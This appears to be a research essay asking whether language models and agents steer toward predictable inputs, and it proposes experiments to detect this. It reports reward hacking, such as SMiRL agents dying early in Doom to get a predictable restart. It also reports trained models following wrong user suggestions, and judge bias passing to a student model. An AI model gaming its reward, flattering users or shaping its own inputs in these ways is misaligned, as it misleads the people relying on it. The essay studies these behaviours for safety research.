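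*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested whether the entropy of a model's own text equals its surprise at human text. Models with up to 72 billion parameters continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. For the base models, surprise at human text stayed steady or fell slightly, but entropy rose as they wrote. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already found this rise in GPT-2 and an older type of network. In the newer study, a model ten times larger had only about 11% less error on Wikipedia articles and stories, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

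A likely cause is that models learn from human text but have to continue their own. A slightly odd token makes the text less like the training data, which makes the next token harder to predict, and the errors accumulate. The minimum-entropy claim implies the opposite for a system trained only on prediction. However, Cao and colleagues studied single texts, and nobody seems to have published the turn-by-turn entropy of the Claude conversations.

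Entropy does fall when developers or users change how the model writes. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, reduced entropy, and in the largest models it reduced it too much. Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the software favors likely tokens, also reduced entropy. At a temperature of τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of repeating the last message and a 20% chance of writing something new, and treat each message as one draw. At a temperature of 0.7, the chance of repeating rises to 88%, and the chance of ten repetitions in a row rises from 11% to 27%.

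Maiti and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, so their sampling settings probably contributed to the loops. But temperature can't explain everything Kong and colleagues observed. When they raised it from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of the model Phi-4 grew 36-fold, but the distance its conversations moved from their starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The words were probably close to random at that setting, and random text doesn't move far in meaning. A conversation can therefore stay in one region of meaning while its wording becomes much harder to predict.

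### A chain that ends in repetition without preferring it

In Maiti and colleagues' experiment, each new message depended only on the previous message, which model was writing and chance. A process whose next state depends only on its current state is a *Markov chain*. We can simplify a conversation to a chain with two states, varied and repetitive:

- A varied conversation becomes repetitive with probability 0.05 on each turn.
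- A repetitive conversation becomes varied again with probability 0.001 on each turn.

The first number roughly matches the experiment. At 5% per turn, 72% of conversations would become repetitive at least once within 25 turns, compared with the 70% that Maiti and colleagues observed. The second number is invented. If r(t) is the probability that the conversation is repetitive after t turns, then

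r(t + 1) = 0.999 × r(t) + 0.05 × (1 − r(t))

Starting from a varied conversation, this gives

r(t) = 0.98 × (1 − 0.949ᵗ)

| Turns | Probability that the conversation is repetitive |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 78% |
| 50 | 91% |
| 100 | 98% |

In the long run, the conversation spends 98% of its time in the repetitive state, only because it takes 20 turns on average to enter that state and 1,000 to leave it. The chain includes no preference for repetition. If escape were impossible, the conversation would end in that state with probability 1.

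Average surprise falls as well. If a varied message carries 100 bits of surprise and a repetitive one carries 5, the average falls from 100 bits to about 7. An observer might conclude that the conversation was minimising surprise.

To check this, we can keep all the probabilities and replace the repetitive state with gibberish that carries 300 bits per message. The chain still spends 98% of its time in the state that is hard to leave, so average surprise now rises to about 296 bits. A system that minimised surprise would try to avoid the gibberish. Cao and colleagues explain rising entropy with a similar simplified model, in which one rare token disrupts everything written after it. The same kind of process can produce very predictable or very unpredictable text, depending on which state is hard to leave.

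### New routes after a disturbance

A conversation can return to repetition after an interruption without any steering. If someone pushes the chain back into the varied state, it will become repetitive again after 20 turns on average. Kong and colleagues tried something similar by adding unrelated passages to the models' prompts every 30 rounds. The conversations briefly left their narrow range and then returned to it. The passages never entered the models' stored memory, so the rest of the conversation history could have caused the return.

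A more revealing experiment would block the usual route to repetition. Suppose that, of the 5% chance of becoming repetitive on each turn, 4 points come from exchanges of thanks and 1 point comes from long lists. An experimenter could delete all thanks before the other model reads them. If the conversation is only drifting, the chance of repetition within 25 turns should fall from 72% to about 22%, because lists would be no more common than before. Models steering toward repetition might write more lists instead.

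An informal test with GPT-5.2 came fairly close to this. The prompt asked for natural conversation and banned frameworks, protocols, decision trees and other structures that the model's conversations usually ended in. By turn 22, the two copies had still built a branching procedure for choosing a ten-minute task. They may have found a new way to pursue the same goal, but a habit strong enough to survive an instruction would look the same. When the prompt also told the models to talk about climbing, they stayed on that topic, though in very technical detail. A decision procedure also isn't obviously easier to predict than ordinary conversation, so even if the models were pursuing a goal, it might have nothing to do with predictability.

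### Influence on a partner

Another sign of steering would be a model that pulls a person or a different model toward text it can predict. Ko and Geiping's mixed debates are relevant to the second case. They measured how far each model's final reply moved from its own self-play endpoint toward its partner's, where 0 means no movement in that direction and 1 means reaching the partner's endpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, averaging 0.27, and each of its five partners moved further toward it than it moved toward them. Across 17 pairings, the two models' final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than their self-play endpoints.

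GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, at 0.67, but it appears in only one of the 17 pairings, with GPT-4o mini. Its score may therefore reflect that partner more than a general tendency to adapt.

Some movement toward a partner would appear even if the partner had no influence. If a model's self-play debate ends unusually far from its partner's endpoint, a new debate will probably end closer by chance. The effect is larger for models whose replies vary more, so those models will look easier to influence. This effect can't easily explain a separate result on style. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more when debating it than when debating themselves.

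Even real and unequal influence doesn't require steering. Suppose that each model's final position is a mixture of its own habit and its partner's position. Put model A's habit at 0 and model B's at 1, and let A give its partner a weight of 0.2 while B gives its partner 0.6:

a = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × b

b = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × a

The solution is a = 0.09 and b = 0.45. B has moved 55% of the way toward A's habit, while A has moved only 9% toward B's. A looks dominant because it copies less, though it does nothing to change B. Claude Haiku may look dominant for the same reason. To find out, an experimenter would have to change how its messages affect its partner and see whether it then chooses different ones.

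The same question applies to the safety tests in which Claude Opus 4 reached the bliss state, since the other participant was pursuing an unrelated aim. Anthropic reports how often Claude's conversations reached that state, but not how much the other participant's writing changed.

### Whether the partner's words become predictable

A model that steers toward predictable input should make its partner's messages easier to predict, since those are the part of the conversation it doesn't write. Self-play is a poor test of this because the same model writes both sides, so its habits appear in both. Pairing different models avoids that problem, but Ko and Geiping measured meaning and style, not perplexity. A partner that comments on the conversation more often may or may not be easier for Claude to predict.

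Messages in a conversation can also become more alike because models match whatever text they can still see. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) studied a simulated technology forum in which models could see only the last three turns. The measured mismatch between messages was 0.272 for neighbouring turns and 0.287 for messages three turns apart, and it rose no further at greater distances. The differences are small, but they fit this explanation.

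This matching could make a partner's replies more predictable even if neither model prefers predictable replies. A researcher could measure Claude Haiku's perplexity on each of its partner's messages in the mixed debates and on the partner's messages from self-play. Lower perplexity in the mixed debates would show that Claude's presence had made the partner easier for Claude to predict. Claude could still have done this by accident, so only a controlled test of its influence could show that it chose its messages for that effect.

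## Agents rewarded for predictable experience

Two models can drift into repetition without either of them seeking it. Agents trained to seek predictability show what deliberate steering toward it looks like. In *SMiRL* (short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained game-playing programs and simulated robots whose only reward was for reaching familiar states.

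### Turning surprise into a reward

A SMiRL agent keeps a statistical model of everything it has observed since the current episode began. Let p(s) be the probability that this model gives to a state s, such as a game screen or the position of a robot's joints. The reward for reaching a new state is

reward = ln p(new state)

Training then works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state.
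2. The program calculates the reward from the model fitted to the earlier states.
3. It adds the new state to the record and refits the model.
4. After collecting enough experience, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more total reward.

In Tetris, the model records how often a block has filled each cell of the board. If a cell has been full 10% of the time, it adds ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the reward when empty and ln 0.1 = −2.30 when full. A tall pile fills many cells that are usually empty, so it greatly reduces the agent's reward.

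The agent also receives the model's current parameters and the elapsed time as input, so it can learn to accept strange states now if they make later states more familiar. Because training maximises total reward, how strongly an action is reinforced depends on how surprising the later states are, an incentive that ordinary pre-training lacks.

SMiRL agents seek sameness over an episode, which is only one kind of predictability. If a screen alternates between black and white, SMiRL's model gives each colour a probability of 1/2, and its surprise never falls. A language model given the same alternation as text would soon predict it almost perfectly, because it conditions on what came just before.

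### What the agents learned

On a small Tetris board, the SMiRL agent learned to play almost perfectly and no longer lost after 3,000 rounds of training. This matched an agent that Berseth and colleagues had rewarded directly for not losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. The estimated entropy of the board was 5.2 for the SMiRL agent, 17.1 for random play and 18.6 for one of the agents rewarded for novelty.

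In the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding toward a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge, and another on a treadmill learned to jump forward to stay on it longer.

The clearest case of steering comes from a maze in which enemies chase the agent. The agent can escape to a safe room, but the doors are in different places each time. The trained agent searched for the doors, which increased surprise early in the episode and greatly reduced it later. It learned to do this only when the researchers added a reward for visiting new places, because without that reward it didn't explore enough to discover the room.

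This behaviour depends on where the doors are, so it isn't a fixed routine. But if someone swapped the left and right keys after training, the agent would probably keep pressing the old ones, because its input doesn't describe the keys. It would then fail the reversal test on its own, as most policies with frozen weights would.

The reward works best in environments where things go wrong unless the agent acts, such as Tetris, where new blocks keep falling. In the Atari game River Raid, the SMiRL agent's states were slightly less predictable than those of random play. The reward can also supplement another reward in tasks where stability is already useful. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added it, with a weight of about 0.12, to the reward of an agent in a simulated energy-pricing system, and energy use became more consistent.

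### The dark room

An old objection to the idea that creatures minimise surprise is that they would then find a dark room and stay there. The objection is usually aimed at active inference, the theory of the brain mentioned earlier. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's version in order to rebut it. Godfrey-Smith argues that a dark room really would reduce surprise, and that its limited appeal shows that perception and action have other purposes.

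SMiRL agents did find "dark rooms", easy ways to make their experience predictable without playing well. In Doom, they learned to die as quickly as possible because a new episode returned them to a familiar starting scene, so Berseth and colleagues had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agents could keep the board simple by stacking pieces in one tower and losing quickly, so the researchers let the episode continue after a loss and kept the record of past states. The impressive play came from agents trained with these changes.

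In 2012, Friston, Thornton and Clark replied to the objection by arguing that surprise is always relative to a creature's model of the world, and that creatures like us expect varied surroundings. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes H[S], the entropy of the states a creature visits, from H[S|m], its long-run surprise given its own model m. The theory concerns the second. Most creatures would find being shut in a dark room very surprising, though *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* allows that a bat might not.

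Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among fifty daylight scenes. Darkness then has a surprise of 6.6 bits each time, and each daylight scene has a surprise of 5.7 bits. The animal should go outside, even though what it sees there varies more.

But an animal that learns from experience will revise these numbers. After a month in the room, it might give darkness a probability of 95%, which makes the surprise only 0.07 bits, so now it should stay. For the reply to work, some expectations have to stay fixed despite the evidence. Defenders accept this and point to expectations that evolution could have built in, such as not being dehydrated. But an expectation that never changes, and that makes the animal act until the world matches it, functions as a preference. A weaker form of Godfrey-Smith's complaint therefore still holds. The theory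 can explain why the animal leaves the room, but only because someone has already written what the animal needs into its predictions.

SMiRL's model normally starts each episode with no expectations and fits whatever happens, so the agent can get high reward in a dark room. In another experiment, the researchers put a picture of a checkerboard at the start of the model's record of observations, and the agent arranged its Tetris blocks into something similar. The reward formula was the same, but the picture gave the agent a goal by making one arrangement familiar in advance.

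A language model has both kinds of expectation. Its frozen weights contain lasting expectations about what text is like, while its context quickly changes what it expects next. An endlessly repeated sentence is odd by the standard of the lasting expectations, but after a few repetitions the model predicts it easily. A language model that actually minimised its surprise would therefore probably have its own version of the dark room, similar to the repetitive loops that base models fall into by accident.

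### Rewarding a language model for confidence

In 2025, several groups trained language models with a reward similar to SMiRL's. They rewarded a model's confidence in its own words rather than checking its answers.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) does this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward would normally come from a checker or a judge. Here it is the model's *self-certainty*:

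self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

In this formula, p is the model's distribution over the next token, U is a distribution that gives every token the same probability, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. With only two possible tokens, a 50–50 prediction would score 0, a 90–10 prediction 0.51, and a 99–1 prediction 1.61.

A closely related method lowers the entropy of the model's predictions. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues' *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025) with the first study of this method in post-training, but considers their analysis limited. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used low entropy as the only reward and found higher scores on five tests of maths and science across several families of models. Some of the largest gains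 were in maths-specialised Qwen models, which often failed to follow instructions and started with scores near zero, so part of their improvement may have come from answering in the right format.

A model can learn to reason better without feedback on whether its answers are right, probably because its confident answers are already correct more often than its hesitant ones, so reinforcing confidence also reinforces correctness. A model that writes "56" confidently in most of its attempts at 7 × 8, and other numbers hesitantly in the rest, will learn to write "56" every time. But if it has learned that 7 × 8 = 54, the same training will make it more confident in 54.

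Rewarding likely text can also make a model's writing less varied. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a version of the student model's starting network as a judge and rewarded the student for text to which the judge assigned high probability. The judge's scores correlated almost perfectly with the student's likelihoods (0.98 to 1.00), so training pushed the student toward its most typical outputs and away from rare ones.

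### Confident outputs are not predictable inputs

The confidence reward depends only on the tokens that the model writes. When a model answers a single maths problem, nothing it writes can change the problem, so the reward does not train it to influence its inputs. It learns to be more confident, and perhaps more repetitive, whatever the problem. Training can still favour early words that make later words in the same answer easier to predict, but this affects only the model's own text.

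An agent that works over many steps can influence the inputs it later receives. Suppose an agent is building a website and can begin by asking the user either an open question or a yes-or-no question. It is equally confident when writing either one. Its next message has an average entropy of 1.2 bits per token after a long, open-ended reply, but 0.3 after a "yes" or "no". If the agent is rewarded for confidence over the whole conversation, training will reinforce the yes-or-no question because the user's reply makes the agent's next message more confident. If developers instead rewarded each message only for its own confidence, both questions would earn the same reward.

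Even in the first case, the agent is learning to get inputs that are easy to *answer*, which need not be easy to *predict*. For example, a tool might return a random 20-digit number for the agent to copy. The number has about 66 bits of surprise, but the agent can copy it with near certainty. Conversely, when a user sends the same request for a new poem every morning, the request is very predictable, but the agent could write many different poems in reply. A confidence reward would favour the number over the request. It would favour predictable inputs only where they also make the reply obvious, as with a user who always answers "yes, continue".

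Developers could remove this gap by including the received tokens in the reward, so that the agent is rewarded more when the user's messages and the tools' results are probable. This would apply SMiRL's objective to conversations, and it would need the same precautions, because ending the task might be the simplest way to make the next message predictable.

### A judge's bias as a reward

A biased judge can shape a new model through reward, as it can by selecting training examples, even if it has no goal of doing so. Suppose a judge scores eight equally good answers, giving 7.02 to the four written in a style familiar to it and 7.00 to the others. GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation, so the familiar answers get +1 and the others −1. The 0.02-point bias becomes the entire training signal, and the policy will shift toward the style familiar to the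 judge.

Kim and Choi found that a judge's preference can pass to a student that never sees anything the judge wrote. Their students, two models with between one and two billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or plain numbers. The judge had been instructed or further trained to prefer some animal, such as elephants. After 80 training steps, the researchers compared each student with a copy whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, text type and animal pair, the student's preference had clearly moved toward its judge's animal. The effect was small, changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% on average, and it rarely changed the student's answers. In two of these combinations, the researchers removed the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, and the effect disappeared.

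The word "elephant" probably mattered more to this influence than the judge's attitude toward the animal, since replacing "You love elephants" with "You hate elephants" left most of the judge's bias toward larger or smaller numbers in place. Attitude did matter somewhat in training, where the loving version moved the student in five of six settings, the hating version in three, and a neutral mention in two. Transfer wasn't detectable when the judge came from a different model family. Such judges had equally strong biases, but they favoured different lists, which didn't affect the student's preferences in the same way.

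### When training would select a taste for predictability

Developers rarely reward predictable inputs directly, so a taste for them would have to spread as a side effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, approach the same question with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

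change in the trait's average level = Cov(w, s)

Here, s measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and w is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A trait spreads if training makes the outputs that show it more likely, whether or not the trait caused the reward. Soubki and colleagues call this *hitchhiking*.

In one experiment, a small Qwen model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions while a user suggested an option. Only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Agreeing with the user had coincided with being right often enough in training for the habit to generalize.

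A habit of seeking predictable inputs could spread in the same way. Suppose that an agent handling customer requests asks the customer to fill in a standard form in 20% of its runs. It succeeds in 70% of these and in 50% of the rest, an average of 54%. Suppose also that each training step multiplies the probability of a type of run by 1 plus half the difference between its success rate and the average:

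| | Share before | Success rate | w | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the form | 20% | 70% | 1.08 | 21.6% |
| Doesn't ask | 80% | 50% | 0.98 | 78.4% |

After about 14 such steps, the agent would use the form in half its runs. If free-form messages led to more success, perhaps because they contained details that the form left out, the agent would use the form less often.

The habit also has to exist before training can amplify it. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait absent from every output could not spread, however closely it was linked to quality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the push a behaviour receives in each batch is proportional to its frequency times its average advantage. With the same advantage, a habit found in one run in five gets 200 times the push of one found in one run in a thousand. A model that already tends to ask for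 standard forms, perhaps from imitating human office workers, would therefore be much more likely to develop the habit further.

This equation describes behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different motives. The agent might request the form because requests of this type usually begin that way, because it has worked out that forms lead to success, or because it wants inputs it can predict. All three motives earn the same reward in this task. In Redwood Research's behavioural selection model, a pattern of thought spreads to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes that pattern to be selected, so training on this task alone would not favour one motive over another. The agent's eventual motive would depend on how likely each was to begin with.

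More varied training would separate predictability from reward, but it probably wouldn't favour agents that want predictability. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that training on more diverse tasks favours reasoning about how to get reward over habits that work in only some tasks. An agent that wanted predictable inputs would do well at processing forms but badly at research, where a search that returns only what the agent already expects is useless. An agent that aimed at reward could ask for forms in the first job and look for surprises in the second.

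An agent would be more likely to develop a preference for predictable inputs if they raised its reward in nearly every task. Ordinary rewards for correct work don't meet this condition, but a confidence reward applied to whole multi-step tasks might come close. An agent trained that way could raise its score in almost any task by arranging to receive simple, routine messages, and each new kind of task would reinforce the habit.

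## Experiments that could detect steering toward predictable inputs

A confidence reward could teach an agent to arrange predictable inputs for itself, but agents might also do this without that training. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, either on assistants or on base models placed in a loop where they act and read the results. There is one short proposal, and some experiments have studied separate parts of the problem. This section proposes three more designs, which cover conversations, choices between sources, and an agent's control over its own memory and helpers.

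### The closest published work

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) predict the effect most directly. They expect a model to start changing the world to match its predictions once a tighter loop connects its actions to what it perceives. That loop runs mainly through retraining, so a test on a model with frozen weights could find nothing even if their prediction is right.

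Frozen models are still worth testing, because training on historical text doesn't settle whether a model would use influence it later acquires. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) adds that a model might search among its possible predictions for the one with the best expected score.

Hubinger and colleagues briefly propose a test in an appendix. Researchers would tell a model that they will try to do whatever it says, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model that makes its own forecasts come true might name a simple experiment with an obvious result. The researchers would then ask again, but tell the model that they will ignore its answer, and see whether the bias toward simple experiments goes away.

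A weakness of this comparison is that a helpful adviser might also suggest simpler experiments to people who are about to carry them out, because simple experiments are less likely to go wrong. A better test would offer a choice of experiments that are equally easy to run, only some of which have obvious results.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* introduced tests of this general kind for other learning systems. These "unit tests" check whether a learning algorithm exploits its influence on its own inputs. Some systems failed them after the researchers added meta-learning, an outer training process that adjusts how the system learns.

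### Measuring surprise at text the agent did not write

All three designs need the same outcome measure, which is the agent's average surprise at the text it receives:

received surprise = −(1/M) × Σ log₂ p(rⱼ)

The sum runs over the M tokens that came from users, tools and documents, and p(rⱼ) is the probability that the agent's network gave to token rⱼ given everything before it. The sum excludes the agent's own tokens, because otherwise an agent could lower its score just by writing confidently. A source with 1.2 bits per token has a perplexity of 2.3 for the agent, and one with 2.4 bits has a perplexity of 5.3.

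This requires access to the network's probabilities, so the tests would mostly have to use models with public weights. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) offers a measure that doesn't need those probabilities. It uses token frequencies in the context, one model's reply and the other model's next message to estimate how predictable the conversation is. But it measures a statistical property of the conversation, not how surprised the agent was.

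*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found an internal signal in a post-trained model, Llama 3.1 70B, that tracks how unlikely the latest token was. Artificially strengthening this signal made the model less certain about what came next. An agent could use such a signal to steer toward predictable inputs. But the experiments tested only how the model reacts to inputs it did not choose, and they did not cover agents working with tools.

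An agent that steers by planning must also be able to anticipate how its actions will change its inputs. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested something close to this by having models answer a question and then write the user's next message. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, most models almost never wrote a plausible response to their own answer. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, sometimes repeated the original question. With ordinary random sampling, its rate of plausible responses rose from 0% to 22% on school maths problems and from 1.5% to 35.9% on difficult science questions.

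A model might recognise a likely response even if it rarely writes one, so a more suitable check would show it two of its possible replies and a real message that followed one of them, then test whether it gives the message a higher probability after the reply it actually followed. If the model does no better than chance, its failure to steer is weak evidence about its preferences.

### Design 1: a conversation with substituted replies

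Suppose an agent is helping a simulated user plan a trip. It could ask "Shall I book the 9:40 train?" or "Which train would suit you?" The user's next message is probably easier to predict after the first question. But transcripts alone can't establish that the question made the difference, since agents may ask yes-or-no questions mostly when users have already made up their minds. The experimenter has to intervene:

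1. Stop the conversation at a randomly chosen turn and collect several replies that human raters consider equally good.
2. Make many copies of the conversation, and insert one of the replies, picked at random, into each.
3. Let the simulated user answer, and calculate the agent's surprise at each answer.

If the user's answers average 0.9 bits per token after the first question and 2.0 bits after the second, the choice of question changes the agent's surprise by 1.1 bits per token. Any general drift toward repetition affects both groups of copies equally, so it can't produce this difference.

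However, the substitution can disturb the agent's predictions. A post-trained model asked to "think of a food" has often chosen one before it starts writing. When Asvin G. and Lindsey started the model's answer with "Haggis is", its predictions for the rest of the answer were less certain than when the prompt had asked about haggis. The experimenter should therefore compare inserted replies only with each other, not with the reply the agent was about to give.

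The next step is to test whether the agent favours replies that make the user predictable. We can't do this by correcting for each reply's likelihood and checking whether the agent still writes such replies more often. A model that samples its replies writes each one exactly as often as its likelihood implies, so the correction would remove any sign of steering.

The comparison needs a second condition in which the reply has no effect. The experimenter tells the agent, truthfully, that the user's next message is already written and will arrive whatever the agent says. For a pair of replies A and B, where A makes the user easier to predict,

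steering score = ln( p(A) / p(B) ) when the user reads the reply − ln( p(A) / p(B) ) when the user doesn't

Suppose A is twice as likely as B when the reply has no effect, and three times as likely when it has one. The score is ln 3 − ln 2 ≈ 0.41. If A is more likely only because it is the more familiar sentence, the ratio should be the same in both conditions and the score should be 0. Both replies should be questions, or neither, because an agent has less reason to ask a question when nobody will answer it.

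A positive score could still have a cause other than a preference for predictable inputs. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that ChatGPT suggested next steps more often after the release of GPT-4o, and that users increasingly went along with them. A user who accepts a suggestion often writes something like "yes, please", which is easy to predict. Developers may have trained ChatGPT to make suggestions because users find them helpful or because they prolong conversations.

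To separate these motives, the experimenter could simulate a user who reverses the usual link between question type and predictability, answering yes-or-no questions with long, rambling stories and open questions with "whatever you think is best". After a few exchanges, an agent that seeks predictable messages should switch to open questions. An agent that asks yes-or-no questions from habit should keep asking them, and so should one that wants to keep the user talking, since those questions now get the longest replies.

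### Design 2: two sources with the same facts

In the second design, an agent answers questions about an unfamiliar subject and can read one of two sources before each question. Both contain the same facts at the same length, but one averages 1.2 bits per token for this agent and the other 2.4. In separate runs, the experimenter assigns the sources at random to check that the agent answers equally well after reading either one.

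The facts should be fictional, so that the agent can't already know them. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to produce many such facts with a program that picks names from lists, draws dates at random and puts them into templates. In one type of task, a work has two possible authors, and three documents support each one.

The sources also need neutral names, because if the predictable source were called Reuters, the agent might choose it for its reputation. Khan, Amani and colleagues tested twelve models in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) and found that several consistently favoured information attributed to particular sources. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found the same in agents doing full searches, even when items from different sources met the user's requirements equally well.

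Position can matter even more. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose between tools with identical descriptions, and the first-listed tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher than the other's (roughly 86% to 14%). Claude instead favoured the second position. Suppose an agent that favours the first position this strongly doesn't care about predictability, but the predictable source happens to come first in 60% of trials. The agent will pick that source 0.6 × 86% + 0.4 × 14% = 57% of the time. Each source should therefore come first in exactly half the trials.

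### How many choices are enough

Suppose the agent picks the predictable source in 116 of 200 trials, or 58%. If it had no preference, the standard error of this share would be √(0.25 / 200) = 0.035, so

z = (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.035 = 2.3

An indifferent agent would land this far from 50%, in either direction, only about 2% of the time.

A weaker preference needs far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs

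n = ( (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05 )² ≈ 780 choices

With only 200 choices, the chance of detecting it would be about 29%, so a negative result would mean little.

A strong position habit further raises the number of choices needed, because the agent is seldom close to undecided. For example, suppose a preference for the predictable source would lead an agent with no position habit to choose it 55% of the time. In an agent that otherwise chooses the first option 86% of the time, the same preference would result in choosing the predictable source about 88% of the time when it comes first and 17% when it comes second, an average of 52.4%. Detecting this preference takes about 1,600 choices, even if the analysis treats the two positions separately.

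These calculations assume that choices are independent, but choices by the same agent in one session usually aren't. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated work to one of two other agents for 50 rounds. They typically settled on one within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, even when it was worse. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) describes a similar problem, in which agents become overconfident about the best action on little evidence and stop exploring.

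Four sessions of 50 rounds also make 200 choices. If each agent settles on one source immediately, and three of the four settle on the predictable one, the total is 150 of 200 and the formula gives z = 7.1, even though the experiment has produced only four independent results. Four coin flips give at least three heads 31% of the time. The simplest solution is to start a new session for every choice. If the agent needs experience with both sources first, the experimenter can have it read samples from each in random order and then record a single choice.

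### Swapping, delaying and charging

A preference found this way could still be a reaction to the samples, because the agent may be continuing the pattern of the text that was easiest for it to read. Three changes to the experiment can help distinguish this from steering.

The first is the reversal test. After the agent has read samples from sources 1 and 2, a message states that the two sources have swapped contents, and the experimenter checks whether the agent changes which source it requests. A control group receives the same message about two equally predictable sources, because the message alone might make agents switch.

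The next step is to add a delay between the choice and its effect. The agent chooses a source, but the next two documents are the same whatever it picks, and only the third comes from the chosen source. A tendency to continue familiar text should have little effect across this gap. If the agent still chooses the predictable source and still follows the swap, its choice depends on what it expects to read later.

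Finally, the experimenter deducts points from the agent's task score whenever it picks the predictable source. Suppose the agent picks this source 58% of the time when no points are deducted, which corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32. In separate trials with two equally predictable sources, deducting one point for picking one of them reduces its share from 50% to 40%, a change of 0.41 in log-odds. The agent is then willing to give up about 0.32 / 0.41 = 0.8 points for the predictable source. Without the separate trials, an agent that ignores points would appear willing to give up any number of them.

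The internal surprise signal could allow a further test, similar to letting a rat eat its fill. While the agent reads samples from the predictable source, the experimenter strengthens the signal so that the network processes the text as if it were surprising. If the agent chooses sources to avoid this state, it should then shift toward the other source. Strengthening the signal also makes the model's output less certain, which would push any strong preference toward 50%, so the informative result would be a shift past 50%, to favouring the other source.

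### Familiarity, usefulness and expected answers

"Predictable" and "familiar" usually go together, so the experimenter needs sources that separate them:

| | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of text | A standard privacy notice | A list of dice rolls |
| Unfamiliar kind of text | An invented word repeated for a page | Random strings of letters |

The task here should not depend on what the text says, so the agent might only have to report how many lines it has. An agent that seeks low surprise should choose from the left column, while one that likes familiar text should choose from the top row.

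Predictable text can also be useful for the task, so the experimenter should vary how useful it is. In one version of the task, the predictable source makes correct answers easier to find. In a second, it contains less of what the agent needs, and in a third, both sources are equally useful. An agent that cares only about the task will choose the predictable source in the first version, avoid it in the second, and split its choices evenly in the third. A preference for predictability would shift choices toward the predictable source in all three.

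Confirmation bias is harder to exclude. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), models had to discover a hidden rule by proposing examples and learning whether they fit. The paper attributes the bias to which examples the models test, not to how they interpret the results. A model that suspects the rule is "even numbers in increasing order" might test 8, 10, 12 and expect a "yes". It will usually get the answer it predicted, but it may only be trying to support its guess, not seeking predictable answers.

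The two motives should lead an agent to treat an expected "no" differently. Suppose the agent can test an example that it is 95% sure fits the rule, one that it is 95% sure doesn't, or one that it considers 50–50. The expected surprise is 0.29 bits for each of the first two and 1 bit for the third. An agent that seeks predictable answers should like the first two equally, whereas one with confirmation bias should favour the first.

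Agents may also fail to use surprising text without avoiding it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, hid complete solutions in agents' working environments. On one benchmark, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. In over 90% of attempts on another, they saw documentation for a command that returned the full solution, but they used the command in under 7%. An agent that merely overlooks surprising information has no reason to give anything up to keep it away, so the experimenter should record which source an agent asks for separately from how much of the text it uses.

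### Design 3: memory, helpers and formats

The third design gives an agent control over what it reads in later sessions. At the end of a session, the agent sees pairs of notes with the same information and keeps one from each pair. In the main condition, it will read the kept notes at the start of its next session. In the control condition, it learns that the notes will go to an archive and that the next session will begin with a fixed set.

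If the agent keeps the more predictable note 62% of the time in the main condition and 60% in the control, almost all of the excess over 50% has nothing to do with future reading. The agent may just think such notes are better written. Comparing two conditions takes more data than comparing one condition with 50%. To distinguish 55% from 50% with the same power as before, the experimenter needs about 1,560 choices in each condition.

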